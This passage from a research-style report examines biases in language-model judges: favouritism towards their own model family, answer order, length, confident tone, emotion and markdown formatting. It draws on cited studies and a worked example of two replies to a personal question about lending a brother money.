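The obvious test for bias compares a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three families 0.460, a difference of 0.160, which looks like strong bias. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501, a difference of −0.004, which looks like no bias.

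But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest, according to the whole panel. A fair judge would also have given Qwen more than the others and Yi less. To see how this distorts the comparison, split a judge's support for a family into parts:

support = 0.5 + the family's strength + this judge's extra support for it

A family's strength is its average support from all four judges minus 0.5. For Qwen that average is 0.563, so its strength is 0.063. The Qwen judge's support for Qwen is 0.620, so its extra support is 0.620 − 0.563 = 0.057.

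Now take the obvious comparison again. Whatever the Qwen judge gives Qwen above 0.5 has to come from the other three families, which each lose a third of it on average. The gap is therefore four thirds of Qwen's whole advantage with that judge:

own family minus other families = 4/3 × (strength + extra support) = 4/3 × (0.063 + 0.057) = 0.160

More than half of this comes from the strength of Qwen's answers. Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' support for the same family. All four judges read the same Qwen answers, so Qwen's strength cancels out:

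own judge minus other judges = 4/3 × extra support = 4/3 × 0.057 = 0.076

Yi's strength is −0.060 and its extra support is 0.057. These almost cancel in the first comparison, giving −0.004. Only the extra support remains in the second, and the result rises to 0.076, the same as Qwen's. The table shows all four families, and the last digit for Llama reflects rounding.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
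|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

On average, a family got 6.7 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The obvious comparison gives the same overall average, because the strengths of the four families cancel out. But it is misleading for deciding which judges are biased, because its results in this study followed the families' strength almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.95.

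The 6.7-point lift slightly overstates how much a judge favours its own family. When the Llama judge compares a Qwen answer with a Llama answer, its own bias lowers Qwen's support, which widens the gap between the Qwen judge and the other judges. If all four judges are equally biased, this effect accounts for a quarter of the lift, and each judge gives its own family about 5 points more than a judge related to neither side would.

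This problem is worse when the only other judge comes from the rival family. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models judge each other's answers to general prompts. The large Qwen model chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, and the large Llama model chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The majority verdict of three unrelated models favoured Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. The Qwen judge therefore seems slightly biased towards its own answers when compared with the Llama judge, but by the standard of the majority verdict it chose them too rarely.

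### Could the related judge be right?

Comparing judges controls for the average quality of a family's answers, but it doesn't show which judge is correct. The Gemma judge may overrate Gemma's answers, or its scores may reflect merits that the other three judges' scores miss. To find out, researchers need a measure of quality from outside the panel.

Awuni and colleagues asked three researchers with graduate training in language technology to compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. Under rules set in advance, they dropped one researcher because that person agreed poorly with the others and gave almost the same confidence rating every time. The other two gave the same verdict on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48.

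The judges' apparent bias towards answers from their own model family did not shrink when the analysis adjusted for the human verdicts. It should have shrunk if the judges favoured those answers because they were better. On the pairs where the researchers could make this check, a judge's odds of supporting an answer were about 45% higher when the answer came from its own family before the adjustment, and about 47% higher after it.

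This evidence is useful but not strong. The two people disagreed on a third of the pairs, so their judgments are a noisy measure of quality, and adjusting for a noisy measure removes only part of any real difference in quality. The check also left out the pairs they disagreed on, which are probably the hardest to judge. Many comparisons of advice would fall into that group.

Indecision can also look like bias. If a judge can't tell which of two answers is better and guesses, it will choose its own answer about half the time when that answer is worse. A researcher might take this for self-preference, but the judge would choose anyone else's worse answer just as often.

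Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies of self-preference. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

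Across 37,448 comparisons, self-preference accounted for 10.4% of the bias that the earlier methods would have reported. On general instructions, a small Llama 3.1 model chose its own worse answers with an average probability of 39%, only about 7 percentage points higher than for other models' worse answers. Some judges still showed considerable self-preference. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the largest Qwen 2.5 model was 19 percentage points more likely to choose its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers.

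The same doubt applies to Yi in Awuni and colleagues' study. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the other families 0.501, about what choosing at random would produce. Since the other judges gave Yi only 0.421, random choices would have produced a lift of 0.079, slightly more than the observed 0.076. The Yi judge may therefore have been unbiased but poor at telling good answers from bad ones. Random choice can't fully explain Gemma's result. The Gemma judge gave its own family 0.543 while the others gave it 0.459, and random choice would account for only about half of that gap.

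### Measuring bias against human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, approached the problem with a regression, a statistical method that estimates several influences on a score at once. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which asked questions or requested summaries. The same nine models then scored all the answers on six qualities, including helpfulness, completeness and logical correctness. Three trained people scored every answer on the same qualities, and their average served as the human anchor. In simplified form, the regression was:

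judge's score = judge's leniency + sensitivity × human score + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its family's answers + error

The leniency term keeps a generous judge from looking biased. This matters when a judge scores each answer separately, but it wasn't a concern in Awuni and colleagues' study, where a judge could support one answer only at another's expense. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), models described how parts of a neural network work. A Gemini 3.1 judge gave Gemini's descriptions 0.67 out of 1, while a GPT-5.4 judge gave them 0.60. That gap alone isn't evidence of family bias, because the Gemini judge was even more generous to GPT-5.4's descriptions, scoring them 0.58 where the GPT-5.4 judge gave them 0.48. The paper found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family.

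The sensitivity term addresses indecision by letting each judge respond more or less strongly to real differences in quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues illustrate the regression with a simulated judge that has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self-preference bonus of 0.25. If two answers each have a human score of 0.5, this judge gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

The real results differed by model family. GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and a small Llama 3 model scored its own answers too low, mostly for faithfulness to the source text. The biases were small, but so were the differences between the models. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o could differ by only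 about 0.02, roughly the size of the bias, so changing the judge could change which ranked higher.

These findings are partly consistent with Awuni and colleagues' results, where Llama had the smallest lift of the four families. Two differences between the studies could explain why one found a small bias in Llama and the other found none: they used different versions of Llama, and one asked judges to choose between answers while the other asked for scores. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in single scores or rubrics. They suggest that a judge may recognise its own answer more easily when it is shown beside another model's.

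The human scores in *Play Favorites* were also noisy. All three people agreed on 81% of the ratings, but mainly because most ratings were high. After correction for chance, their agreement averaged only 0.28. If a judge's answers were better than the human scores indicated, some of that quality would appear in the regression as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with scores from unrelated model judges in place of the human ones, and the GPT and Claude biases remained. Adjusting for answer length hardly changed the results.

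The researchers avoided overly subjective prompts. That makes the human scores a better standard, but it also makes it less certain that the results apply to questions like whether to lend a brother money.

### Why a judge might favour familiar text

A judge can favour answers from related models without knowing which model wrote them. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The same probabilities show how predictable another model's text is to the judge. Models from one family share much of their training and tend to phrase things alike, so a judge should find answers from related models easier to predict.

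Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable judges found the first 400 characters of each answer. Judges gave a typical token a probability of about 50% when the answer came from their own model family and about 25% when it came from another family. They also tended to support the answer they found more predictable.

The researchers then added predictability to the statistical model, which already controlled for quality, style and length. The same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. The odds of support for an answer from the judge's own family went from about 35% higher to about 12% higher.

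Familiarity may not cause 61% of the bias. Training may have taught a family of models both to write in a certain way and to value that way of writing when judging, in which case predictability would accompany the bias without causing it. A judge might also find good writing easier to predict. Coefficients in this type of statistical model can also change when a researcher adds a variable, even if the variable explains none of the original effect. A direct test would vary how predictable the answers are while keeping their quality the same, but Awuni and colleagues did not run one.

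In Pombal and colleagues' study, the strength of self-preference was more closely related to a judge's ability to recognise its own answers, and to their length, than to how predictable they were. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style while keeping the content nearly unchanged. The self-preference of a small Llama 3.1 model fell from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2, and that of a larger one from 3.3 to 1.4, so much of the bias must have depended on wording.

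If familiarity is a cause, it could affect how judges rate advice even when every candidate comes from an unrelated family. A judge could probably predict much of reply A, which uses a stock format, but probably not reply B's question, which depends on this woman's story. Advice that fits one person's circumstances may often be less predictable than advice that would fit anyone, so judges that prefer familiar text could penalise one of the main features of wise reasoning. No study described here tested this.

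### Some judges mark themselves down

Although the bias is called "self-preference", a model can be biased against its own answers as well as towards them. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 general prompts, including one that asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead. Two separate models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first scored all the answers out of ten. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

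Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against answers of equal quality. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when both answers came from other models. This removes the effect of general preferences, such as for a certain style, to the extent that other models' answers satisfy them equally well.

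Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three were close to neutral. LongCat, from the Chinese company Meituan, consistently chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with 43% for other models' answers, a bias of 31 percentage points towards itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with 42% for other models' answers, a bias of 23 points against itself. Models that were good at recognising clearly better answers were not reliably less biased.

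The method depends on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judging which answers are equally good. Three human experts sorted difficult cases into groups of similar quality, and their groupings matched the automatic labels about 80% of the time. Yang and colleagues did not separate self-preference from same-family bias, since a model's answers could be compared with those of related models.

Studies can reach opposite results for the same model. *Play Favorites*, which used human scores as the standard, found that GPT-4o favoured its own answers. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's rating of itself with the average rating from other judges on a set of difficult prompts. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the other judges did, while GLM-4-flash, a small model, rated itself 90% higher. The two studies used different prompts and different standards, so it isn't clear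 which difference reversed the result for GPT-4o.

Newer judges also vary in how much they favour their own answers. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference in five of six judges and a bias close to zero in Claude Haiku 4.5. Pombal and colleagues had found that the same Claude model strongly favoured its own answers on programming tasks but marked them down on medical ones.

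Feedback on someone's writing is a form of advice, and *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how different judges rated feedback from the same model families, as Awuni and colleagues did for general prompts. A Gemma judge gave feedback from a smaller Gemma model a win rate 3.8 percentage points higher than the other judges did, and a Llama judge favoured its relative by 2.6 points. A Qwen judge gave its relative a win rate 2.8 points lower than the other judges did, although Qwen had clearly favoured its own family on general prompts. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's bias on one task applies to another.

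### Health and child safety

Pombal and colleagues ran the largest of these studies to use material close to personal advice. They used HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 yes-or-no criteria written by people. Twelve models answered the users and then judged one another's answers against the criteria. The researchers had no human verdicts, so they compared the judgments with the majority vote of five large judges from different families.

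GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points too many on a 100-point scale, after adjustment for its overall generosity. The smallest Gemma 3 model gave itself almost 11 too many. The Llama models showed no clear bias towards themselves or each other. The five-judge standard probably hid some of the bias because it included judges related to the models under test.

Self-preference was relatively weak on whether an answer followed instructions. It was stronger on criteria about communication, on criteria about referring people to emergency care, and on criteria that described a fault. On a fault criterion, a biased judge fails to mark the fault when it appears in the judge's own answer.

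The result on referrals is compatible with Reese and colleagues' finding that their judges were most accurate when checking whether a reply referred a user with symptoms of psychosis to a professional. A judge can be right nearly every time and still make most of its few mistakes in its own favour. Overall agreement with people would not reveal this, so a developer needs to compare a judge's mistakes on its own answers with its mistakes on other models' answers.

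Judges can favour their own answers even when the criteria are clear. Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on criteria that a computer can check, such as whether an answer contains no commas or whether a program passes a test. When an answer failed such a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if it was their own. So even if a rubric asked only whether a reply mentions the first two loans, a related judge could be more likely to pass a reply that doesn't.

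*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026) tested how chatbots respond to risks to children. Some of the 500 prompts come from a child who, for example, wants the chatbot to replace a therapist. Others come from people who want help deceiving or exploiting children. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored the responses, and those scoring above a set threshold counted as unacceptable.

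The researchers ran a regression on 7,489 of these verdicts, controlling for each judge's strictness and each chatbot's overall quality. The odds that a judge would find a response unacceptable were about 30% lower when the response came from the judge's own model family (a coefficient of −0.350). A judge that would reject 30 of 100 responses from an unrelated model would reject about 23 of 100 comparable responses from its own family.

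Krishna-Kumar and colleagues call this a same-family effect, but the five chatbots in the regression included only one from each judge's family, the judge itself. The estimate therefore measures judges' leniency towards their own responses and provides little evidence about how they treat related models. The regression also didn't include human verdicts, so it can't show whether the judges were too lenient with themselves or too strict with the other chatbots. The chatbots' ranking changed little after adjusting for the bias, because the differences between them were far larger than the bias.

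Judges may also treat their own family's responses differently when describing them rather than rating them. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) had models label personality traits in pairs of responses, and tested whether Gemini and Claude labelled their own families differently. Of 40 traits, it found significant differences on 17 for Gemini and 13 for Claude, though the average differences were small. Labelling a trait resembles scoring a reply for humility or flexibility, so the finding is a reason to check each criterion in a wisdom rubric separately.

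### What this means for the loan example

A bias of a few points makes little difference when one reply is clearly wiser. If nearly every careful reader would prefer reply B, a Qwen judge will probably choose it too, even if a Qwen model wrote reply A. The bias matters when the replies are close in quality, and when a developer adds up many verdicts.

Suppose a developer compares a new Qwen model with a Llama model on 1,000 questions like the woman's, and the two give equally wise advice. A neutral judge would choose each model about 500 times. A Qwen judge with a 5-point bias would choose Qwen about 550 times. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the developer would conclude that Qwen gives better advice. Asking more questions would reduce random error but not the bias. If the developer then trained the new model on those verdicts, that could build the bias into it.

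Awuni and colleagues estimated how often the choice of judges changes the outcome. Their standard was a panel with one judge from each of the four families. Panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates disagreed with this standard on 18.5% of outcomes. Same-family bias did not cause all of these disagreements, since judges also differ in other ways. A panel of only Gemma judges disagreed with the standard on 58.3% of outcomes, largely because Gemma often changed its choice when the order of the answers was reversed.

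The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a model family that wrote none of the replies. Removing model names is not enough, because wording can reveal a reply's origin, and a judge may favour familiar wording without recognising its source. Asking a second model from the judge's own family to check the verdict is also a weak remedy. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested judges on factual questions with misleading cues and found that a checker from another family corrected more errors than a related one on three of the four kinds of cue.

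If an unrelated judge isn't available, a developer can measure the bias and subtract it, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest. This requires human scores or another independent standard for similar replies. The bias would also have to be measured on advice questions, because it changes so much from task to task.

Breaking the judgment into parts can also reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues had four of their self-favouring judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then counted which answer won on most of the five. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict was less reliable and sometimes increased the bias slightly. For the loan question, a developer would need to replace the five criteria with ones for wise reasoning, such as humility and perspective-taking.

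Rewriting both replies in the same style, as Chen and colleagues did, would make their origins harder to detect. But style matters more in advice than in most of the answers these studies tested. If the rewrite turned reply B's careful questions into brisk instructions, the comparison would be fairer to the two models, but reply B would lose part of what made it wise.

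## Do the order, length and tone of advice change the verdict?

A judge can prefer one piece of advice because it came first, is longer or sounds more confident, none of which makes it wiser. Order affects the best current judges much less than it affected judges from 2024, and padding an answer now tends to count against it. Tone and formatting still change many verdicts. The evidence comes mostly from general prompts, school problems and summaries. None of the experiments below measured wisdom, and few used anything close to personal advice.

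### Why noise can't explain the reversals

Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of its position in the prompt. Awuni and colleagues compared judges from four model families, showing them every pair of answers in both orders. A judge that went by content alone would have chosen the first answer half the time on average. These judges chose it 77.8% of the time, and in 55.4% of pairs their choice changed when the order was reversed.

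An inconsistent judge will sometimes reverse its verdict without having any position bias. Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y, is unaffected by their order, and picks X with probability p each time. It reverses if it picks X and then Y, which has probability p(1 − p), or Y and then X, which has probability (1 − p)p. Together:

reversal rate from noise = 2p(1 − p)

Suppose a judge compares the same two pieces of advice twice, and each time independently picks a given one with probability p. If p is 0.9, the judge reverses on 18% of pairs, and if p is 0.7, on 42%. The rate peaks at 50% when p is 0.5 and the judge is choosing at random. A mix of easy and hard pairs can't average above 50% because no single pair exceeds it, so independent noise can't fully explain a rate of 55.4%.

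A judge that goes purely by position follows a different formula. If it picks the first answer with probability q, it names different winners whenever it picks the same position twice:

reversal rate from position = q² + (1 − q)²

The Gemma judge reversed on 78.8% of pairs, which this formula gives when q is 0.88. The Yi judge's 53.4% corresponds to a q of about 0.63. Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) fall below the 50% limit, so their reversals could come from noise, a milder position bias or both. Content must have affected some verdicts, though, because if all four judges had judged by position alone and still chosen the first answer 77.8% of the time, they would have reversed on at least 65% of pairs.

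### Order in newer judges

In a language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites evidence that this design favours earlier text, and that models make best use of information at the beginning or end of their input. But some judges favour the second answer. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on their order in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those cases, and whichever came first in one.

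Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared older and newer judges on 439 pairs of answers to requests ranging from coding to role play. They swapped the order of the answers, and also sent each prompt twice in the same order to measure how many verdicts changed by chance. Beyond those expected by chance, swapping changed 37 verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o, and only 1 to 6 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

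Other recent tests found larger effects. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* made four judges choose between summaries, with no ties allowed, and they reversed 24% to 53% of their verdicts. The highest rate, for DeepSeek-V3.1, is slightly above what noise alone could produce. At least two of those judges date from 2025, and rival summaries of one text may be closer in quality than the pairs Lukassen and colleagues used. Small models are especially unreliable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that three small models gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of pairs. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the smallest Qwen 3 judge changed 32% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, while the strongest judges changed 12% to 15%.

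Typed decision models, a new and cheaper type of judge, also show a clear position bias. They return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them, and swapping the order of the answers changed 8 to 24 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore order. The probabilities help to identify which verdicts are likely to change. In most of the tests, which covered order and other irrelevant cues, the cue reversed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. Choosing between two thoughtful replies to the same personal question will often be a close call, so order may matter more for such pairs than for the average pair.

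### What asking in both orders costs

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge always picks the first reply. Reply B, the short one that asks about the earlier loans, earns 1 point when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so it averages 0.5. Reply A also averages 0.5, so the position bias cancels out.

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results doubles the cost. It also produces a tie whenever the judge changes its choice after the order is swapped. A judge might have a real but weak preference for one reply that its position bias overrides, and averaging erases that preference. When Awuni and colleagues looked only at pairs on which a judge kept to its choice, the extra support for the judge's own model family rose from 6.7 points to 21.1. They don't treat the higher figure as a correction,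 since some judges supplied many more consistent pairs than others. But it does suggest that ties can hide much of a real preference, whether the preference is a bias or good judgement.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured the effect of asking in both orders on five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On general prompts, where people had called 24% of the pairs ties, it raised the judges' agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On a second set, where one answer in each pair was clearly better and the other was superficially attractive, asking in both orders lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11 points because it turned correct verdicts into ties.

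If a judge's choice between two replies reverses when their order is swapped, averaging the two verdicts gives a tie. This matters less to a developer comparing two models over a thousand questions, because each tie adds half a point to both sides and the pairs on which the judge is consistent still show which model is ahead. But a developer who has to choose one of two replies to send to a user gets no decision from a tie. It also helps to know whether the judge called the replies equal in both orders or reversed its choice. A plain average scores both cases at 0.5, but *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* counts them separately.

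If the judge returns probabilities, averaging those preserves more information than averaging verdicts. Suppose it gives reply B a 0.9 chance of being better when B comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The two verdicts conflict and make a tie, but the average probability is 0.65, so reply B wins. Lukassen and colleagues found that this method changed the accuracy of typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Another approach, which *DIAL* (2026) develops, includes order in the statistical model that ranks the answers. In its simplest form:

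log-odds that X beats Y = quality of X − quality of Y + bonus for coming first

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. The model estimates the bonus from many comparisons and removes it from the ranking, as long as the order varies from pair to pair.

Order still affects the scores when a judge rates replies one at a time with a rubric, because the rubric has an order too. Xu and colleagues ranked several answers to each prompt, first with the rubric in one fixed order and then with a balanced mix of orders. Even for the judge with the least order bias, the top-ranked answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

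### Padding and substance

Length bias is a tendency to score longer answers higher regardless of quality. It most likely comes from the human choices that models learn from. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes that these choices favour long answers overall, although individuals often disagree about how much detail they want.

The cleanest test of length adds words without adding information. In mid-2025, Soumik had models judge 50 answers averaging 64 words against expanded versions averaging 178. The share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama and Gemini clearly favored padding, while the other two were neutral or slightly against it.

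Judges from 2026 mostly penalize padding. Lukassen and colleagues used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one of them better because it was clearer. When they padded the less clear answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy at picking the better one fell from 86% to 72%, while the newer judges were barely affected. When they padded the clearer answer instead, the median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 85%. Some of these changed verdicts may not be mistakes, because padding makes an answer less clear.

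*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of the 21 judges it tested on general prompts, but cautioned against assuming the same for other tasks and rubrics. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that longer answers did better in medicine. Among answers to the same question scored by the same judge, a doubling in length went with a rise of 0.59 points in the rubric score and 1.31 places in the ranking. In multi-turn medical conversations, the rise in score was between 0.68 and 1.23 points.

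These findings are compatible, because the medical study didn't add filler. Its longer answers may have won by meeting more of the rubric's criteria. A judge that isn't swayed by padding can still prefer whichever answer makes more points. That preference would be enough to favour reply A, whose extra length consists of real suggestions: a written agreement, a repayment schedule and a rule for missed payments. Those suggestions may be sensible but irrelevant if the brother never repaid the first two loans.

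### Scoring at equal length

Length-controlled scoring, which Soumik credits to Dubois and colleagues (2024), estimates what the verdicts would have been if the answers had been equally long. It fits a regression to many verdicts, with the difference in length as one of the predictors.

Suppose a developer compares the model that wrote reply A with the model that wrote reply B on many questions. Model A's replies are four times as long as model B's in half the pairs and twice as long in the other half.

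| Length of model A's reply | Model A wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Four times model B's | 69% | 0.8 |
| Twice model B's | 55% | 0.2 |
| Equal to model B's (predicted) | 40% | −0.4 |

Model A wins 62% of all the comparisons. But its log-odds fall by 0.6 each time its advantage in length halves, which gives the regression:

log-odds that A wins = −0.4 + 0.6 × number of doublings in length

With no doublings, only the −0.4 remains, which gives model A a 40% chance of winning. So model A leads in the raw results but falls behind model B after the correction.

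The corrected figure assumes that the trend continues to equal length, although the developer never observed a pair of equal length. Such pairs will often be missing when the models have very different habits. The figure also assumes that length itself adds nothing of value. If model A's longer replies win because they mention a risk that model B's replies miss, such as the woman falling behind on her own rent, the regression treats that advantage as an effect of length and removes it from the corrected figure.

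In one case in Soumik's experiments, five judges compared full answers to 25 questions with the same answers cut to about 40% of their length. Every judge preferred the full answer at least 88% of the time, as they should have. A correction for length fitted to those verdicts would clearly be wrong, because it would treat a sound preference as a bias.

The relation between length and quality also varies. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the preferred answers tended to be more verbose in one collection of comparisons and less verbose in another. A length correction estimated on general prompts may therefore be too strong or too weak for advice. Human ratings can't settle how strong it should be without further work, because trained coders also gave longer answers somewhat higher scores for wise reasoning.

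A simpler remedy is to correct for length in the judge's prompt. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) told its judges not to consider the length of a conversation. The remaining effect of total length was tiny and favoured shorter interviews, but interviews with longer individual turns still did better. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) used a judge prompt for emotional support that sets fixed penalties for length, on the grounds that long replies can burden someone in distress. A winning reply of 300 to 480 words loses one level of its advantage, and a reply of more than 480 words must be much better to win at all. But this rule would treat a 40-word reply and a 290-word reply alike, and it would penalise a long reply to someone who had asked for detail.

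A remedy for one bias can also strengthen another. When Soumik had judges reason step by step, fill in a rubric and compare each pair in both orders, three of the five agreed with people significantly more often on general prompts. But on the padded pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 went from slightly preferring the shorter version (−0.12) to slightly preferring the longer one (+0.14), and GPT-4o's score on the same scale rose from −0.04 to +0.28.

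### Confidence and hedging

Reply A sounds certain, while reply B is explicitly conditional on missing facts. Researchers test whether judges reward certainty itself by rewriting a text to sound more or less confident without changing its content.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) had language models review versions of research papers that differed in how confident they sounded. The models gave the confident versions better reviews, often by enough to change the decision to accept or reject. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) compared hedged and confident job-interview answers with identical technical content. A Llama judge credited none of the hedged answers with a clear understanding of the subject, but praised five of the eleven confident ones for exceptional competence or deep understanding. The sample was small and the judge was an older model, but the result is consistent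 with the one on research papers.

Hedging in these experiments was empty, because the writer knew the same facts in both versions. Reply B's uncertainty, however, is justified, because nobody has told the adviser what happened to the first two loans. A judge that reacts to phrases such as "it depends" would penalise both the empty hedging and Reply B's intellectual humility. A rubric that awards points for humility may instead reward empty hedging. A developer could check for both errors by inserting the same hedges into replies to two versions of the woman's question, one that leaves out the history of the loans and one that includes it. A good judge would value the hedges more when the history is missing.

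### Emotion and formatting

Emotional tone had the largest effect of any cue that Lukassen and colleagues tested. They used 150 mathematics and science questions whose answers GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, with instructions to keep the content and length the same. The median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30% when the better answer had the emotional tone, but hardly changed when the worse answer had it. Cheerfulness had the smallest effect, but the median judge still kept its original verdict only 56% of the time.

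Some of those reactions may be reasonable. One angry answer to an arithmetic question about car prices opened with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and many readers would prefer the calm version. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had people rate padded and emotional rewrites, and cites their ratings as support for calling the judges' reactions biased. But an outburst in an arithmetic answer is different from kindness towards a woman worried about her brother. Tone is part of what makes advice helpful, and Lukassen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to tasks in which the judge stands in for a human reader. Their experiment shows that tone can outweigh other qualities in a judge's verdict, but not whether warmth would help or hurt a reply to a personal question.

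Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text, and showed them each pair in both orders. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. For every judge, the effect of formatting was far larger than the effect of position measured with two identical answers.

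To see whether markdown was simply easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs without knowing the judges' choices. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Two people are too few to give a precise human figure, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance. The judges' preference was also much weaker for creative writing than for factual and technical questions. Soumik didn't test advice, which could resemble either category.

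Asking the judge to reason first reduced the preference for markdown but did not remove it. The preference fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Putting both answers in the same format removes the difference in formatting, but it also keeps the judge from crediting structure that sometimes helps the reader. If the woman decides to lend the money, for example, she may find five numbered steps easier to follow than a paragraph.

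### How reply B could lose

Reply B is short, unformatted and uncertain, and it asks questions instead of giving a recommendation. *Diverging Preferences* warns that judges may unfairly penalize models that ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, because a judge may pick a winner at least as readily when people disagree as when they agree. In one set of comparisons, the paper's 2024 judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which people were divided and 73.1% of those on which they largely agreed.

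Several modest biases can add up to a wrong verdict. In an invented example, a judge going on substance alone would choose reply B over reply A 69% of the time, a log-odds of +0.8. Placing B second lowers the log-odds by 0.4, and placing it first raises them by 0.4. A's length lowers them by 0.5, and A's numbered steps lower them by a further 0.6.

- If reply B comes second, its log-odds are 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.7, and it wins 33% of the time.
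- If it comes first, its log-odds are +0.1, and it wins 52% of the time.
- If the developer asks in both orders, it wins 43% of the time on average, so the less wise reply still comes out ahead.
- If the developer also puts both replies in plain paragraphs, it wins 57% of the time.

A developer can test for these effects by changing one feature at a time. They can turn reply A into a paragraph with the same wording, or put reply B's questions in a numbered list. If either change reverses the verdict, the judge was responding to layout. Length is harder to isolate, because cutting reply A to three sentences would remove some of its advice.

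As a more general remedy, Cao and colleagues had 21 judges compare pairs of answers both overall and on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity, specificity and stated uncertainty. The judges mostly agreed on how the answers differed but gave those differences different weights. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of a given quality. In one pair of replies about a home workout, all 19 judges in the analysis found the same reply more specific and nearly all found the other more insightful, but they split 8 to 11 on which was better.

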